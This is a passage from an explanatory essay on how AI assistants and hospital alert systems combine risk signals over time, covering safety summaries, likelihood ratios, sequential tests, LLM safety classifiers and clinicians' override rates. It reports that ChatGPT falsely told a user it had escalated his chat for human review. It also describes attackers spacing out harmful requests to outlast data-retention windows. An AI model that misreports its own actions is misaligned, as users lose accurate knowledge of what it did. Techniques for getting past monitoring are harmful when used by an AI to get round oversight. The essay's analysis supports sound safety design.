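The summaries presumably contributed little to the gains within one conversation, because they are meant to carry facts from one conversation to another. Those gains suggest that training can reduce the weakness OpenAI admitted in 2025. The gains across conversations reflect both the summaries and the training to use them, and OpenAI does not separate the two effects.

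The biggest omission is the baseline rates. If "50%" is a relative improvement, the rate of safe responses could have risen from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. If it means percentage points, the rate could have gone from 40% to 90%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, the earlier rate in the long suicide and self-harm conversations was at most 67% on the relative reading and at most 50% on the other. ChatGPT therefore failed at least a third of these tests before the update. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so this is not the failure rate in everyday use, but it does show a serious problem that needed fixing.

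OpenAI also had the summaries evaluated more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. Factuality matters more, because a false summary can mislead, while an irrelevant one can be ignored. OpenAI does not say who did the rating or how the scores were distributed. An average of 4.34 could mean that about two-thirds of the ratings were fours and the rest fives, which would suggest mostly small errors. On a scale starting at 1, it could also mean that about one rating in six was a one and the rest were fives.

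It also does not report how often the summaries lead to needless caution. The nearest evidence is a test of ordinary chats, in which responses stayed "broadly comparable" and users had no meaningful preference between those written with and without summaries. That is reassuring about general answer quality, especially given how often models in PersistBench misused their memories. But the test does not establish what happens when someone with a summary about suicidal thoughts asks an innocent question that sounds alarming. Such people are probably rare in everyday chats, and they are the people a summary is most likely to inconvenience.

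These missing figures are becoming more important as OpenAI relies more on earlier conversations. In October 2026 it announced that ChatGPT would be more cautious about sharing information open to misuse if recent chats showed warning signs of violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). OpenAI also plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). That report would be a natural place to publish how often ChatGPT is needlessly cautious.

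### Reviewing whole accounts

AI companies also look for dangerous patterns from outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that scan users' content and behaviour for possible violations. If these systems flag a conversation or account, trained staff examine the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and relevant patterns over time. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user, who can appeal. OpenAI says it limits reviewers' access to personal information, but does not say how long it keeps their records.

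Human reviewers can notice a joke or a piece of fiction that a classifier has misread, but they can't act on a dangerous conversation that the automated systems never flag. The assistant talking to the user may also be unable to see the reviewers' findings. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it promised to "escalate this conversation internally" and later told him the chat was marked for human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could neither start a review nor see whether automatic systems had flagged anything. Brooks then wrote to the support team, whose first personal reply explained how to change the name ChatGPT used for him.

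### When to forget

The longer software keeps a note, the more harm an error in it can do. Suppose a user asks about a parent's lisinopril and the software records that the user takes it. Every later question about painkillers could then trigger an irrelevant warning. In a conversation, the user can see and correct the misunderstanding, but OpenAI's May post does not specify whether users can read or correct their safety summaries.

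Even an accurate note can become unfair over time. Someone who had suicidal thoughts after a bereavement may have recovered by the time they ask about medicines for a trip, and may resent an assistant that still treats them as fragile. Such notes are also among the most sensitive information a company can hold. A leak or a court order could expose them, and users who know about them may stop mentioning their distress, which would give the assistant less information. Narrow scope and early expiry reduce all these risks.

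Keeping more records is most justified when someone deliberately spreads a harmful project over many requests. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of a person who asks about weaknesses in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect. An attacker who knows that records are deleted after a week can wait that long between requests. Anthropic therefore requires business customers who use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days, as Axios reports in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, but called it essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests.

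OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, a proposed compromise for business customers who want OpenAI to keep none of their data. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions, while the content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer controls. OpenAI's staff receive only the category and severity of a suspected problem. This protects privacy, but staff cannot check a flag against the conversation unless the customer shares it, so mistakes may be harder to correct. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026, and it does not cover ordinary ChatGPT subscriptions.

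Anthropic's argument is persuasive for cyberattacks but less so for users in distress, who are not usually trying to outwait a safety system. Notes about these users should probably expire sooner, although a past suicide attempt can remain relevant for years. A single expiry period also works badly for medical facts. Last night's vomiting matters for a few days, a lisinopril prescription matters until it changes, and chronic kidney disease usually matters for life. An assistant could ask whether the user still takes a drug when that next matters, instead of raising an alert over every ageing fact, as the Swiss paracetamol software did with patients' weights.

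## Estimating risk from accumulated signals

After an assistant has gathered the relevant facts from earlier messages, it has to estimate how dangerous they are together. Hospital burden scores do this with points that researchers derived from patients' records. There are no such points for remarks to a chatbot, but the arithmetic is similar, and a few invented figures can show where a simple design goes wrong.

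### Why checking each message separately fails

The simplest system checks each message by itself and flags the conversation if any message looks dangerous. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 40-message conversations (1 − 0.995⁴⁰).

If one conversation in 1,000 is dangerous and the system catches 90% of those, 100,000 conversations produce 90 correct flags and about 18,150 mistaken ones, so only about 0.5% of the flags are right. If the system instead judges each conversation once, as a whole, with the same 90% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% per conversation rather than per message, it makes about 500 mistaken flags, and about 15% of its flags are right. A false-alarm rate therefore means little unless the developer says whether it is per message or per conversation.

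Real errors are not independent. A novelist whose murder scene sets off the detector once will probably set it off again, so the errors cluster in fewer conversations. If the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless messages, the share of harmless 40-message conversations with a flag could be anywhere from 0.5%, if the errors all fall in the same few conversations, to 20%, if no conversation gets more than one.

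Hospitals see the same gap in systems that keep recalculating a patient's risk. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. After the first two hours, only 1.7% to 2.9% of the model's predictions were high enough to trigger an alert. Yet 12.4% of stays without sepsis had at least one false alert, partly because alerts were much more common in the first two hours. There were six false alerts for every true one.

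One remedy is to wait for repeated warnings. The system in *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* calculates a risk every hour and raises an alert only after several high results within a set period. Alerting at the first high result would have caused false alarms for about 20% of patients without sepsis. Waiting cut this to about 3%, but also reduced the share of sepsis cases caught from 93% to 88%. The figures imply that about half of the test patients had sepsis, so the reported positive predictive value of 96% is far too high for an ordinary ward. If 3.3% of patients had sepsis and the error rates stayed the same, about 48% of alerts would be correct, compared with 14% without the wait.

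AI companies' classifiers can have lower false-alarm rates than the invented 0.5%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a system that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for an earlier version. If those rates applied independently to each exchange in a 40-exchange conversation, the new system would flag about 2% of such conversations and the old one about 14%. Even 2% could be too high for a danger this rare.

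Whole conversations may also be easier to judge consistently. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) reports that a safety system and human annotators agreed almost perfectly on whether a conversation contained risk, but less well on which message first showed it. But an assistant cannot wait until the conversation ends, so it needs to estimate the risk before each reply from everything said so far.

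### Updating the odds

Doctors have a standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It uses odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is not, so a probability of one in 1,000 is odds of 1 to 999. The strength of a piece of evidence is its *likelihood ratio*, how many times more common the evidence is in dangerous cases than in harmless ones. The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024, *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*).

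For example, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a mammogram detects 80% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women, so its likelihood ratio is 8. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, a positive result changes the odds from 1:99 to 8:99, a probability of about 7%. Physicians asked for this probability often give the 80% detection rate instead. A conversation can contain dozens of weak signs, so intuition is probably even less reliable there.

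Suppose, using invented figures, that a 79-year-old man asks an assistant how much ibuprofen to take for his knee, and that ibuprofen would be dangerous for one in 1,000 people who ask this. Earlier he mentioned "heart tablets" without naming them (likelihood ratio 5). He also said that he gets up several times a night to urinate (ratio 4) and gave his age (ratio 3). Multiplying the three ratios gives 60, which raises the odds from 1 to 999 to 60 to 999, a probability of 5.7%. The strongest sign alone would have given only 0.5%.

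Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are *conditionally independent*, meaning that having one sign does not make the others more or less likely, either among people in danger or among people who are not. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls this a strong assumption even for two medical tests.

Another man might say that he has high blood pressure, is cutting down on salt because of it, and has bought a home monitor. Taken separately, these remarks also have ratios of 5, 4 and 3. But the remarks about salt and the monitor add little once the assistant knows about the blood pressure. If the three have a combined ratio of 7, the odds are 7 to 999 and the probability is 0.7%. Multiplying the separate ratios would give a probability about eight times too high.

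Overlap is likely to be a serious problem for an assistant with several kinds of memory. A single remark can reach the model through the conversation, a saved note and a safety summary, but it still counts only once as evidence. Someone upset about losing a job may also mention it in every message. *Conditional independence as a statistical assessment of evidence integration processes* shows that repeating even a weak medical test eventually gives an accurate answer, but only while the repeats stay conditionally independent. Repeated mentions of the same lost job don't meet that condition, so they can't be counted as separate pieces of evidence.

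There are several ways to reduce the double counting:

- A designer can ask what each fact adds to those already known. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* takes this approach to pain, swelling and redness in a knee, which can all be aspects of the same inflammation.
- If two findings are strongly correlated, the system can count only one. *Honey authenticity*, on forensic reports about suspect honey, treats this as the conservative option.
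- The system can shrink every ratio. *BayesPath* (2026), about AI that reads pathology slides, uses a correction for the fact that its many views come from one slide. Taking the square root of each ratio, for example, would turn 60 into about 7.7.

Shrinking gives nearly the right answer for the man with high blood pressure, but it would cut the 79-year-old's estimated risk from 5.7% to 0.8%, even though his signs are independent. It is better to identify the overlap where possible.

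Context must also be able to lower the estimated risk. Suppose the 79-year-old adds that a pharmacist went through all his medicines last week and said that ibuprofen was fine. If people in danger are only a fifth as likely to report this as people who are not, the report has a ratio of 0.2. The combined ratio falls from 60 to 12, and the probability from 5.7% to 1.2%. A system that only adds up warning signs would stay at 5.7% and go higher with any later sign, so its estimates for its most frequent users would gradually rise simply because they had told it more.

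Some reassuring facts work by explaining a warning sign. If the person looking for a new home for the dog says that the new landlord doesn't allow pets, the question about the dog is no longer evidence of risk. If that question had a ratio of 5, the explanation has a ratio of 0.2, which cancels it. Any earlier remark about being a burden still counts in full.

How much a reassurance is worth depends on who gives it. The man with the sore knee has little reason to lie about a pharmacist, but a user who intends to hurt someone has good reason to sound harmless. When a user might intend to hurt someone, facts that are hard to fake, or that the user mentioned before they mattered, deserve more weight.

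Estimating combined risk this way assumes that the facts belong to the same person. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that merging unrelated harmless requests can make them look harmful and lead to false blocks. If a household shares an account, combining one person's lisinopril with another's ibuprofen could produce this kind of mistake.

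### When a warning is worth giving

A probability of 5.7% does not by itself tell the assistant whether to warn. That depends on how much good a warranted warning does and how much a needless one costs. Let *p* be the probability of danger, *B* the benefit of a warranted warning and *C* the cost of a needless one. The expected benefit of warning is *pB*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. The two are equal when

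*p*\* = *C* / (*B* + *C*),

so the assistant should warn if the probability is above *p*\*. Nixon and colleagues trace the formula to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years ago on whether to treat a patient.

Suppose a warranted warning does 100 units of good and a needless one does 1 unit of harm, perhaps through the time it takes to read. The threshold is then 1/101, or about 1%. But a needless warning may also add to alert fatigue, which researchers have tried to measure in hospitals. If including that effect raises the harm to 5 units, the threshold becomes 5/105, or about 4.8%. These invented values give the following results for the ibuprofen cases.

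| Case | Combined ratio | Probability of danger | Cost 1 (threshold 1%) | Cost 5 (threshold 4.8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent signs | 60 | 5.7% | Warn | Warn |
| The same signs and a pharmacist's check | 12 | 1.2% | Warn | Don't warn |
| Three overlapping signs | 7 | 0.7% | Don't warn | Don't warn |

Counting lost attention changes the decision only for the man whose pharmacist has already checked his medicines, which seems sensible. By the same formula, turning every flag from the message-by-message detector into a warning would do more harm than good, even without counting lost attention, because only 0.5% of its flags were right. For the detector that judged whole conversations, 15% of the flags were right, which is enough to justify a warning whether or not lost attention is counted.

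*B* measures the good a warning does, so it is small if nobody can act on the warning, as may have been true of the heart-rhythm alerts in Rosenberg's Colorado study. *C* varies, since a user's tenth needless warning in a week probably reduces their attention more than the first.

Few designers could defend specific numbers for these benefits and costs. Nixon and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the probability, *p*, instead. Acting is justified if missing a real case would be at least (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as acting needlessly, which is about 17 times for the 79-year-old. A designer only has to judge whether failing to warn him would be at least 17 times as bad as warning him needlessly.

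Nixon and colleagues give an example with almost the same probability. A healthy woman of 40 has bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, and about a 6% chance of developing them. Treatment would make sense only if leaving her untreated were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They doubt that it is, given the side effects of antibiotics and the risk of resistance, and they recommend waiting. A sentence about ibuprofen is far less of a burden than a course of antibiotics, so a 6% risk can justify a warning even when it doesn't justify treatment.

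Doctors can also order a test before deciding. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two probability thresholds. The doctor does nothing below the lower one, treats above the upper one, and tests in between. An assistant can ask a question instead of ordering a test. The answer to "Which heart tablets do you take?" could greatly raise or lower the 79-year-old's probability, and asking him would be more useful than a general warning. Questions also take up attention, so they are most worthwhile when the answer could change the advice.

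### When to act and when to keep watching

The threshold formula compares warning now with not warning at all. A conversation often allows a third option, waiting for the next message. Statisticians developed *sequential tests* for this kind of decision.

Abraham Wald devised the best-known sequential test, the sequential probability ratio test, during the Second World War. A system using it multiplies the likelihood ratios as evidence arrives and compares the result with two limits. For a false-alarm rate α and a miss rate β, the upper limit is roughly (1 − β)/α and the lower one β/(1 − α). With a 0.5% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, the limits are 180 and about 0.1. The system acts if the combined ratio reaches 180, stops monitoring if it falls to 0.1, and otherwise continues.

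In theory, this solves the problem of repeated checking. If the ratios are correct, the chance that a harmless conversation ever reaches 180 is at most 1 in 180, or about 0.6%, however long it lasts. A ratio of 180 would also raise a probability of 1 in 1,000 to about 15%, the same as for the detector that made one judgement per conversation.

The 79-year-old's signs have a combined ratio of 60, so the assistant would keep watching under Wald's test but warn him under the threshold formula at either cost. The results differ because the limits in Wald's test are based on chosen error rates and don't account for benefits and costs. Waiting is reasonable if another message will probably settle the matter and the danger is not immediate. If the man is about to take the tablets, the assistant should warn him or ask its question now.

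Wald's test also assumes that a conversation is either dangerous or harmless from beginning to end. People change, and someone who chatted happily about recipes for a month may then lose a job. The *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, looks for such a change. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives the rule as

*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + *Z*ᵢ),

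where *Z*ᵢ is the logarithm of the latest likelihood ratio. The system raises an alarm when *S* reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones.

The zero in the formula keeps the CUSUM from going negative, so a long run of harmless messages can't offset later worrying ones. Suppose a worrying message has a ratio of 4, worth 2 points on a scale where each doubling counts as 1, and an ordinary message has a ratio of ½, worth −1. After 20 ordinary messages, a plain running total is −20, but the CUSUM is still 0. If the next four messages are worrying, worrying, ordinary and worrying, the CUSUM goes to 2, 4, 3 and then 5. With a threshold of 5, it raises an alarm, while the plain total is still at −15.

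Repeatedly restarting from zero has drawbacks. Given enough messages, a CUSUM will raise a false alarm in almost any conversation. It also discards reassurance that should last. The pharmacist's check would have no effect on later questions about ibuprofen if it arrived while the sum was at zero. Lasting facts about a person therefore belong in the starting odds, and the CUSUM is better suited to things that change, such as mood.

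*SafeDream* (2026) applies the method to conversations with language models. It converts each message's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations, so ordinary chat keeps the sum near zero. If the sum enters a grey zone below the alarm level, the system examines the conversation more closely before deciding.

These methods need reliable likelihood ratios, which are hard to get from conversations. Xie (2026) explains in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that each message depends on what came before, users adapt to the replies, and updates change the model. An assistant that keeps asking whether someone is sad will hear more about sadness and may count the answers as new evidence. A user who resented the last warning may stop mentioning symptoms. Xie still recommends sequential alarms for deployed systems, but with methods that account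 for dependence.

Using the wrong statistical model can greatly delay detection. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) used CUSUM to detect when a language model starts making things up. A version that assumed simple bell-curve distributions took 41 tokens, or word fragments, to detect the change, against a theoretical minimum of 1.3. A version that learned its scoring from data had a much shorter delay, though still well above the minimum.

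A single conversation may also be too short to establish what is normal. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, gave older models 100-turn tasks, such as tracking a budget, and tested whether CUSUM and similar methods could detect when the answers got worse. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, so the detectors never had a normal period for comparison. They have the same problem when a user is already in distress in the first message.

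Şenol also calculated the smallest drop in accuracy that a detector could reliably find from 20 answers, starting from 80% accuracy and allowing a 5% false-alarm rate. With one look at the data, it was 24 percentage points. Dividing the same false-alarm allowance among 67 looks raised it to 38. In simulations of the detectors themselves, the drop had to be about 50 points to be found in a single conversation, or 20 points when six conversations were pooled. The study concerns wrong answers rather than users in danger, but the shortage of data is similar. A company can pool conversations to learn whether its assistant is getting worse, but not to learn whether one particular person needs help.

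### A running score or a language model's judgement

A developer can avoid specifying likelihood ratios by giving a language model the whole transcript and asking how dangerous it looks. A good model can recognize that the salt and the monitor both follow from high blood pressure, or that the landlord's rule explains the question about the dog. Someone designing an explicit score would have to anticipate such connections.

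Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) compared the two approaches in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They measured how often a dangerous conversation scored higher than a harmless one, so guessing would give 50%. On artificial conversations, a simple weighted sum of three warning signals scored about 60%, while three language models that read the transcripts scored close to 100%. On conversations with messages written by people, one of the three fell to about 70% and another stayed above 99%. A trained scoring model reached 92%. Reading the transcript can work very well, but the result depends on the model, and a model that does well on artificial conversations may do worse on messages written by people.

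The threshold formula needs calibrated probabilities, not just a correct ranking of conversations. About 5% of the conversations that a system rates at 5% risk should turn out to be dangerous. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested whether language models can do the arithmetic of updating probabilities from evidence. The models had to identify fictional proteins from a series of experiments, with all the relevant probabilities in the prompt. They updated badly without step-by-step reasoning, but modern models that reasoned first were almost exact on the simpler version of the task. On a harder version that required simulation, models reported results of simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could execute code.

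The more worrying result for assistants is that models contradicted themselves across separate conversations. Filbry and colleagues asked models for probabilities of related events and looked for contradictions, such as giving 60% and 50% to two outcomes that cannot both happen. Most sets of answers were contradictory when the questions were asked in separate chats. Within one chat, contradictions fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4. The researchers recommend letting models update the probabilities but keeping an explicit record of the current ones, partly so that people can inspect it.

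Other experiments found more specific faults. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) fed evidence to seven older open models one message at a time. The larger models often became too confident when predicting coin flips, and in medical triage they tended to push moderately urgent cases towards the extremes. Models also judged urgency less well when talking with the patient than when only observing, which is a reason to have a separate model estimate risk. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models became much less likely to convict a defendant when weak evidence followed strong evidence, although the order should not matter. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models got worse at updating their beliefs over long interactions.

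A yes-or-no verdict also makes the threshold hard to adjust. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that gives numerical scores, so operators can choose their own threshold. With false alarms limited to 5% of safe test items, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, compared with 66.1% for the next best model. However, if each message independently had a 5% chance of a false alarm, 87% of harmless 40-message conversations would be flagged at least once.

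Explicit scores are easier to check and correct than a language model's verdict. If the software has wrongly recorded a parent's lisinopril as the user's, a reviewer can see how many points that entry added and remove it. A language model can explain its verdict fluently, but the explanation may not reflect how it reached that verdict. Keeping the facts in a separate record could also help the model. In Şenol's long tasks, replacing the transcript with a correct summary of the current state raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. Those summaries came from software that computed the state exactly, and Şenol expects summaries written by a model to help less.

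Reading every transcript with a second language model is expensive, so companies do it selectively. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads the main model's internal activity, scores every request at almost no extra cost. The system relies on the probe alone when the score is very low or very high, and uses a language model only for scores in between. This combination made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error margins were wide. When choosing cut-offs, the researchers gave the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests.

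Cunningham and colleagues' system also begins by checking every exchange with a method that uses little compute. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to a more accurate classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first check because a flag leads to further checking instead of a refusal. To catch combined risks, though, the first check must also consider earlier messages, or Thursday's question about ibuprofen will never reach the second stage.

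## How often clinicians override alerts, and what follows

A warning usually helps only if someone acts on it. Hospitals can measure how often that happens because their software records each alert and whether the clinician changed the order. Clinicians override most drug interaction alerts, often sensibly, and researchers have had trouble showing that the alerts protect patients.

### Override rates

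O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies of how clinicians respond to interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. An earlier meta-analysis of 16 studies, *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), found a rate of 90% (85% to 95%).

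Neither average is a good guide to a particular hospital. In the 2024 analysis, the I² statistic was 100%, meaning that practically all the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than chance. Hospitals flag different interactions, and researchers count overrides differently. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* describes a hospital where many physicians who had apparently accepted an alert later placed the same order again. A simple log would count these alerts as accepted, but the researchers counted them as overrides if the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours. Studies without such a rule may overstate how often doctors follow advice.

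Override rates have not obviously improved with time. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that doctors at one hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts, and it cites early studies with rates of 58%, 88% and 95%.

### When an override is the right decision

Some dangerous combinations are safe enough with monitoring. The heart drug amiodarone raises the level of digoxin, another heart drug, but a doctor can prescribe both and check the digoxin level with a blood test. Some patients have also taken a combination for years without trouble, and the alert reappears at each renewal.

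The alert may also be wrong. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 alerts for very severe interactions at a large teaching hospital between 2019 and 2021. Almost half concerned two kinds of blood thinner. Doctors often switch patients between blood thinners, and the software looked for overlapping drugs over too long a period, so many of these patients were probably never going to take both at once. Doctors overrode 88.2% of all the alerts. When pharmacists reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases.

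Other researchers have judged far more overrides inappropriate. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Both doctors' behaviour and the standards reviewers use to judge it probably vary a good deal.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, reports that the share of interaction overrides that were appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%. The 0% comes from just 15 overrides in *Determining Inappropriate Medication Alerts from "Inaccurate Warning" Overrides* (2018), which covered only cases where intensive-care staff had ticked "Inaccurate warning" as their reason. Reviewers in that study called an override inappropriate if the combination put the patient at risk, however rare the resulting condition might be, so few overrides of genuine interactions could count as appropriate.

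A more troubling disagreement is between two studies of outpatients in Boston. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, judged 68.2% of interaction overrides appropriate. The 2020 review also lists a study by Nanji and colleagues in which the figure was 12%. Both studies cover 2009 to 2011 and report an override rate of 60.2%, and Nanji is an author of both, so they probably drew on the same alerts. Slight and colleagues sampled only the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, which should, if anything, have lowered their percentage. Different criteria for an appropriate override must account for much of the gap, so these percentages are hard to interpret unless the researchers state their criteria.

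### What doctors tick and what they do

Many systems require a reason before allowing an override. Slight and colleagues compared the reasons doctors selected with what the patients' records showed afterwards. The first two results in the table cover only overrides the researchers had already judged appropriate.

| Reason ticked | Share of the 496 overrides | What the records showed |
|---|---|---|
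| Will monitor as recommended | 43.9% | Doctor monitored the patient in 43 of 121 cases (36%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 16.9% | Doctor adjusted or managed the dose in 21 of 35 cases (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 15.7% | Patient had taken both drugs for long enough in 63 of 78 cases (81%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 16.1% | Notes contained a possible reason in 70 of 80 cases (88%) |

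Doctors who said they would monitor the patient usually ordered no test within the period the researchers allowed, which ranged from three days for methotrexate to 12 weeks for some other tests. Some may have monitored without recording it, for example by asking about symptoms. Even so, the records more often supported the doctors who gave no reason than those who ticked "will monitor". Doctors may choose that phrase so often because it sounds responsible and dismisses the alert.

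The 68.2% also seems generous once missing follow-up is considered. Doctors took the necessary action in 63.3% of the overrides that Slight and colleagues judged appropriate, so only 214 of the 496 overrides (43%) were both acceptable in principle and properly followed up.

Hospitals learn more from typed explanations, but doctors rarely write them. Slight and colleagues found 18 among the 496 overrides. In 13 of these, the doctor gave a specific fact about the case, for example that another professional had recommended the drug or that the patient had stopped taking one of the two drugs. A hospital could use such comments to correct its medication lists.

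The reasons clinicians select when overriding alerts can also help to find faulty alerts, though few clinicians use them that way. In the intensive-care study of overrides marked "Inaccurate warning", only 22 of 493 clinicians ever chose that reason, which accounted for 1% of all overrides. They were usually right about allergy alerts, where reviewers agreed with 40 of 48 overrides. Yet staff corrected only one of the allergy entries during the patients' stay, so the others could set off the same alert again. Clinicians elsewhere more readily dismiss alerts as unimportant. Chou and colleagues cite a study by Wright and colleagues in which "not clinically significant" was the second most common reason across ten sites.

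When a doctor overrides an alert by ticking "will monitor", the hospital's software could prepare the blood test order, making the monitoring more likely to happen. Similarly, if a user answers an AI assistant's warning with "I'll ask my pharmacist", the assistant can wait until the user next mentions the drug and then ask what the pharmacist said, without repeating the warning.

### Harm after an override

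Only five of the 23 studies in the 2020 review examined *adverse drug events*, injuries caused by a medicine. The most informative is a prospective study by Wong and colleagues in six intensive care units at a Boston hospital. Clinicians overrode 88.5% of 24,231 alerts about interactions, allergies, doses, kidney function and drugs unsuitable for older people. Two pharmacists examined 2,448 of the overrides using criteria set in advance and judged 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know those verdicts, then decided whether the patient had suffered the kind of harm the alert described.

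In one intensive care study, there were 16.5 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. Most of these events were possible rather than definite effects of the drug, which is unsurprising because delirium or an abnormal heart rhythm can have many causes in these patients.

The large gap does not mean that following the alerts would have prevented most of the harm. Many of the events were rises in the QT interval on the heart tracing to above 500 milliseconds, and the pharmacists had considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging the override. Patients whose interval was already long were probably more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to cross that threshold later. Still, the result shows that a pharmacist with the patient's record can identify the riskier overrides. Software with the same record might be able to do some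 of this before showing an alert.

One patient had a QT interval of 535 milliseconds on admission and was taking ritonavir, an antiviral drug. A clinician overrode an alert about adding the antidepressant trazodone to quetiapine, a sedating antipsychotic. The patient's heart stopped, and the patient died a few days later. Reviewers considered the override a possible cause. The alert covered only trazodone and quetiapine, whereas a burden score could also have counted ritonavir and the long QT interval.

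Earlier work had similar results. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarizes a retrospective intensive-care study of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm. The researchers identified seven adverse events and found that such events were more likely after inappropriate overrides.

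Results from intensive care may be too favourable, because staff watch these patients closely. Nanji and colleagues studied a whole 793-bed teaching hospital over three years. According to Becker's Hospital Review, clinicians overrode 73.3% of alerts about allergies, interactions and duplicate drugs, and about 60% of overrides were appropriate. But when the software suggested a different medicine because of a patient's kidney function, only 2.2% of overrides were appropriate. In Wong and colleagues' study, 87.5% of kidney alert overrides were appropriate, largely because many of those alerts concerned routine potassium and magnesium replacement. Nanji and colleagues did not measure whether inappropriate overrides harmed patients.

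### Do interaction alerts help patients?

Studies of overrides cannot show whether alerts make patients better off, because that requires a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians did not see the alerts. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, searched for such comparisons published from 1990 through 2024. They found only seven randomized trials and one prospective cohort study, with 43,413 patients in total.

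They report most results as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between care with and without alerts.

| Outcome | Odds ratio with alerts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in prescribing | 2.08 | 1.01 to 4.27 |
| Targeted adverse drug interactions | 0.86 | 0.56 to 1.34 |
| Death | 1.94 | 0.88 to 4.29 |

The alerts probably changed what clinicians prescribed, although the lower end of the interval is close to no effect. The best estimate is a 14% reduction in the odds of targeted adverse interactions, but the data are compatible with anything from a 44% reduction to a 34% increase.

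Mortality was 0.14% with alerts and 0.07% without, but these rates rest on very few deaths. Even if every patient in the review counted towards this comparison and the groups were equal in size, there would have been about 30 deaths with alerts and 15 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The only other sign of a benefit to patients was a hospital stay three hours shorter in one study, a difference Holbrook and colleagues call possibly irrelevant.

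A review published the same month sounds much more positive. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, covered 69 studies of all kinds of prescribing alerts, and 58 reported better prescribing. Seven of the 11 studies that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage.

There are good reasons to give Holbrook and colleagues' result more weight on interactions. Bell and colleagues counted favourable studies without pooling their results, and most of the studies did not meet their quality criteria. Weaker designs also found improved prescribing more often, in 50 of the 56 non-randomized studies compared with 8 of the 13 randomized trials. In a before-and-after study, it is easy to credit an alert with an improvement that had another cause.

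The same design can also make an alert look harmful. In Rosenberg's Colorado study, patients had higher odds of dying in hospital after the QT alert went live, and 79% higher odds of dying within a year. A message about a drug order seems unlikely to have caused this. Only 3% of the azithromycin orders came from the period before the alert, so the two groups of patients may have differed in ways that the statistical adjustment missed.

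### Useless alerts or inadequate trials?

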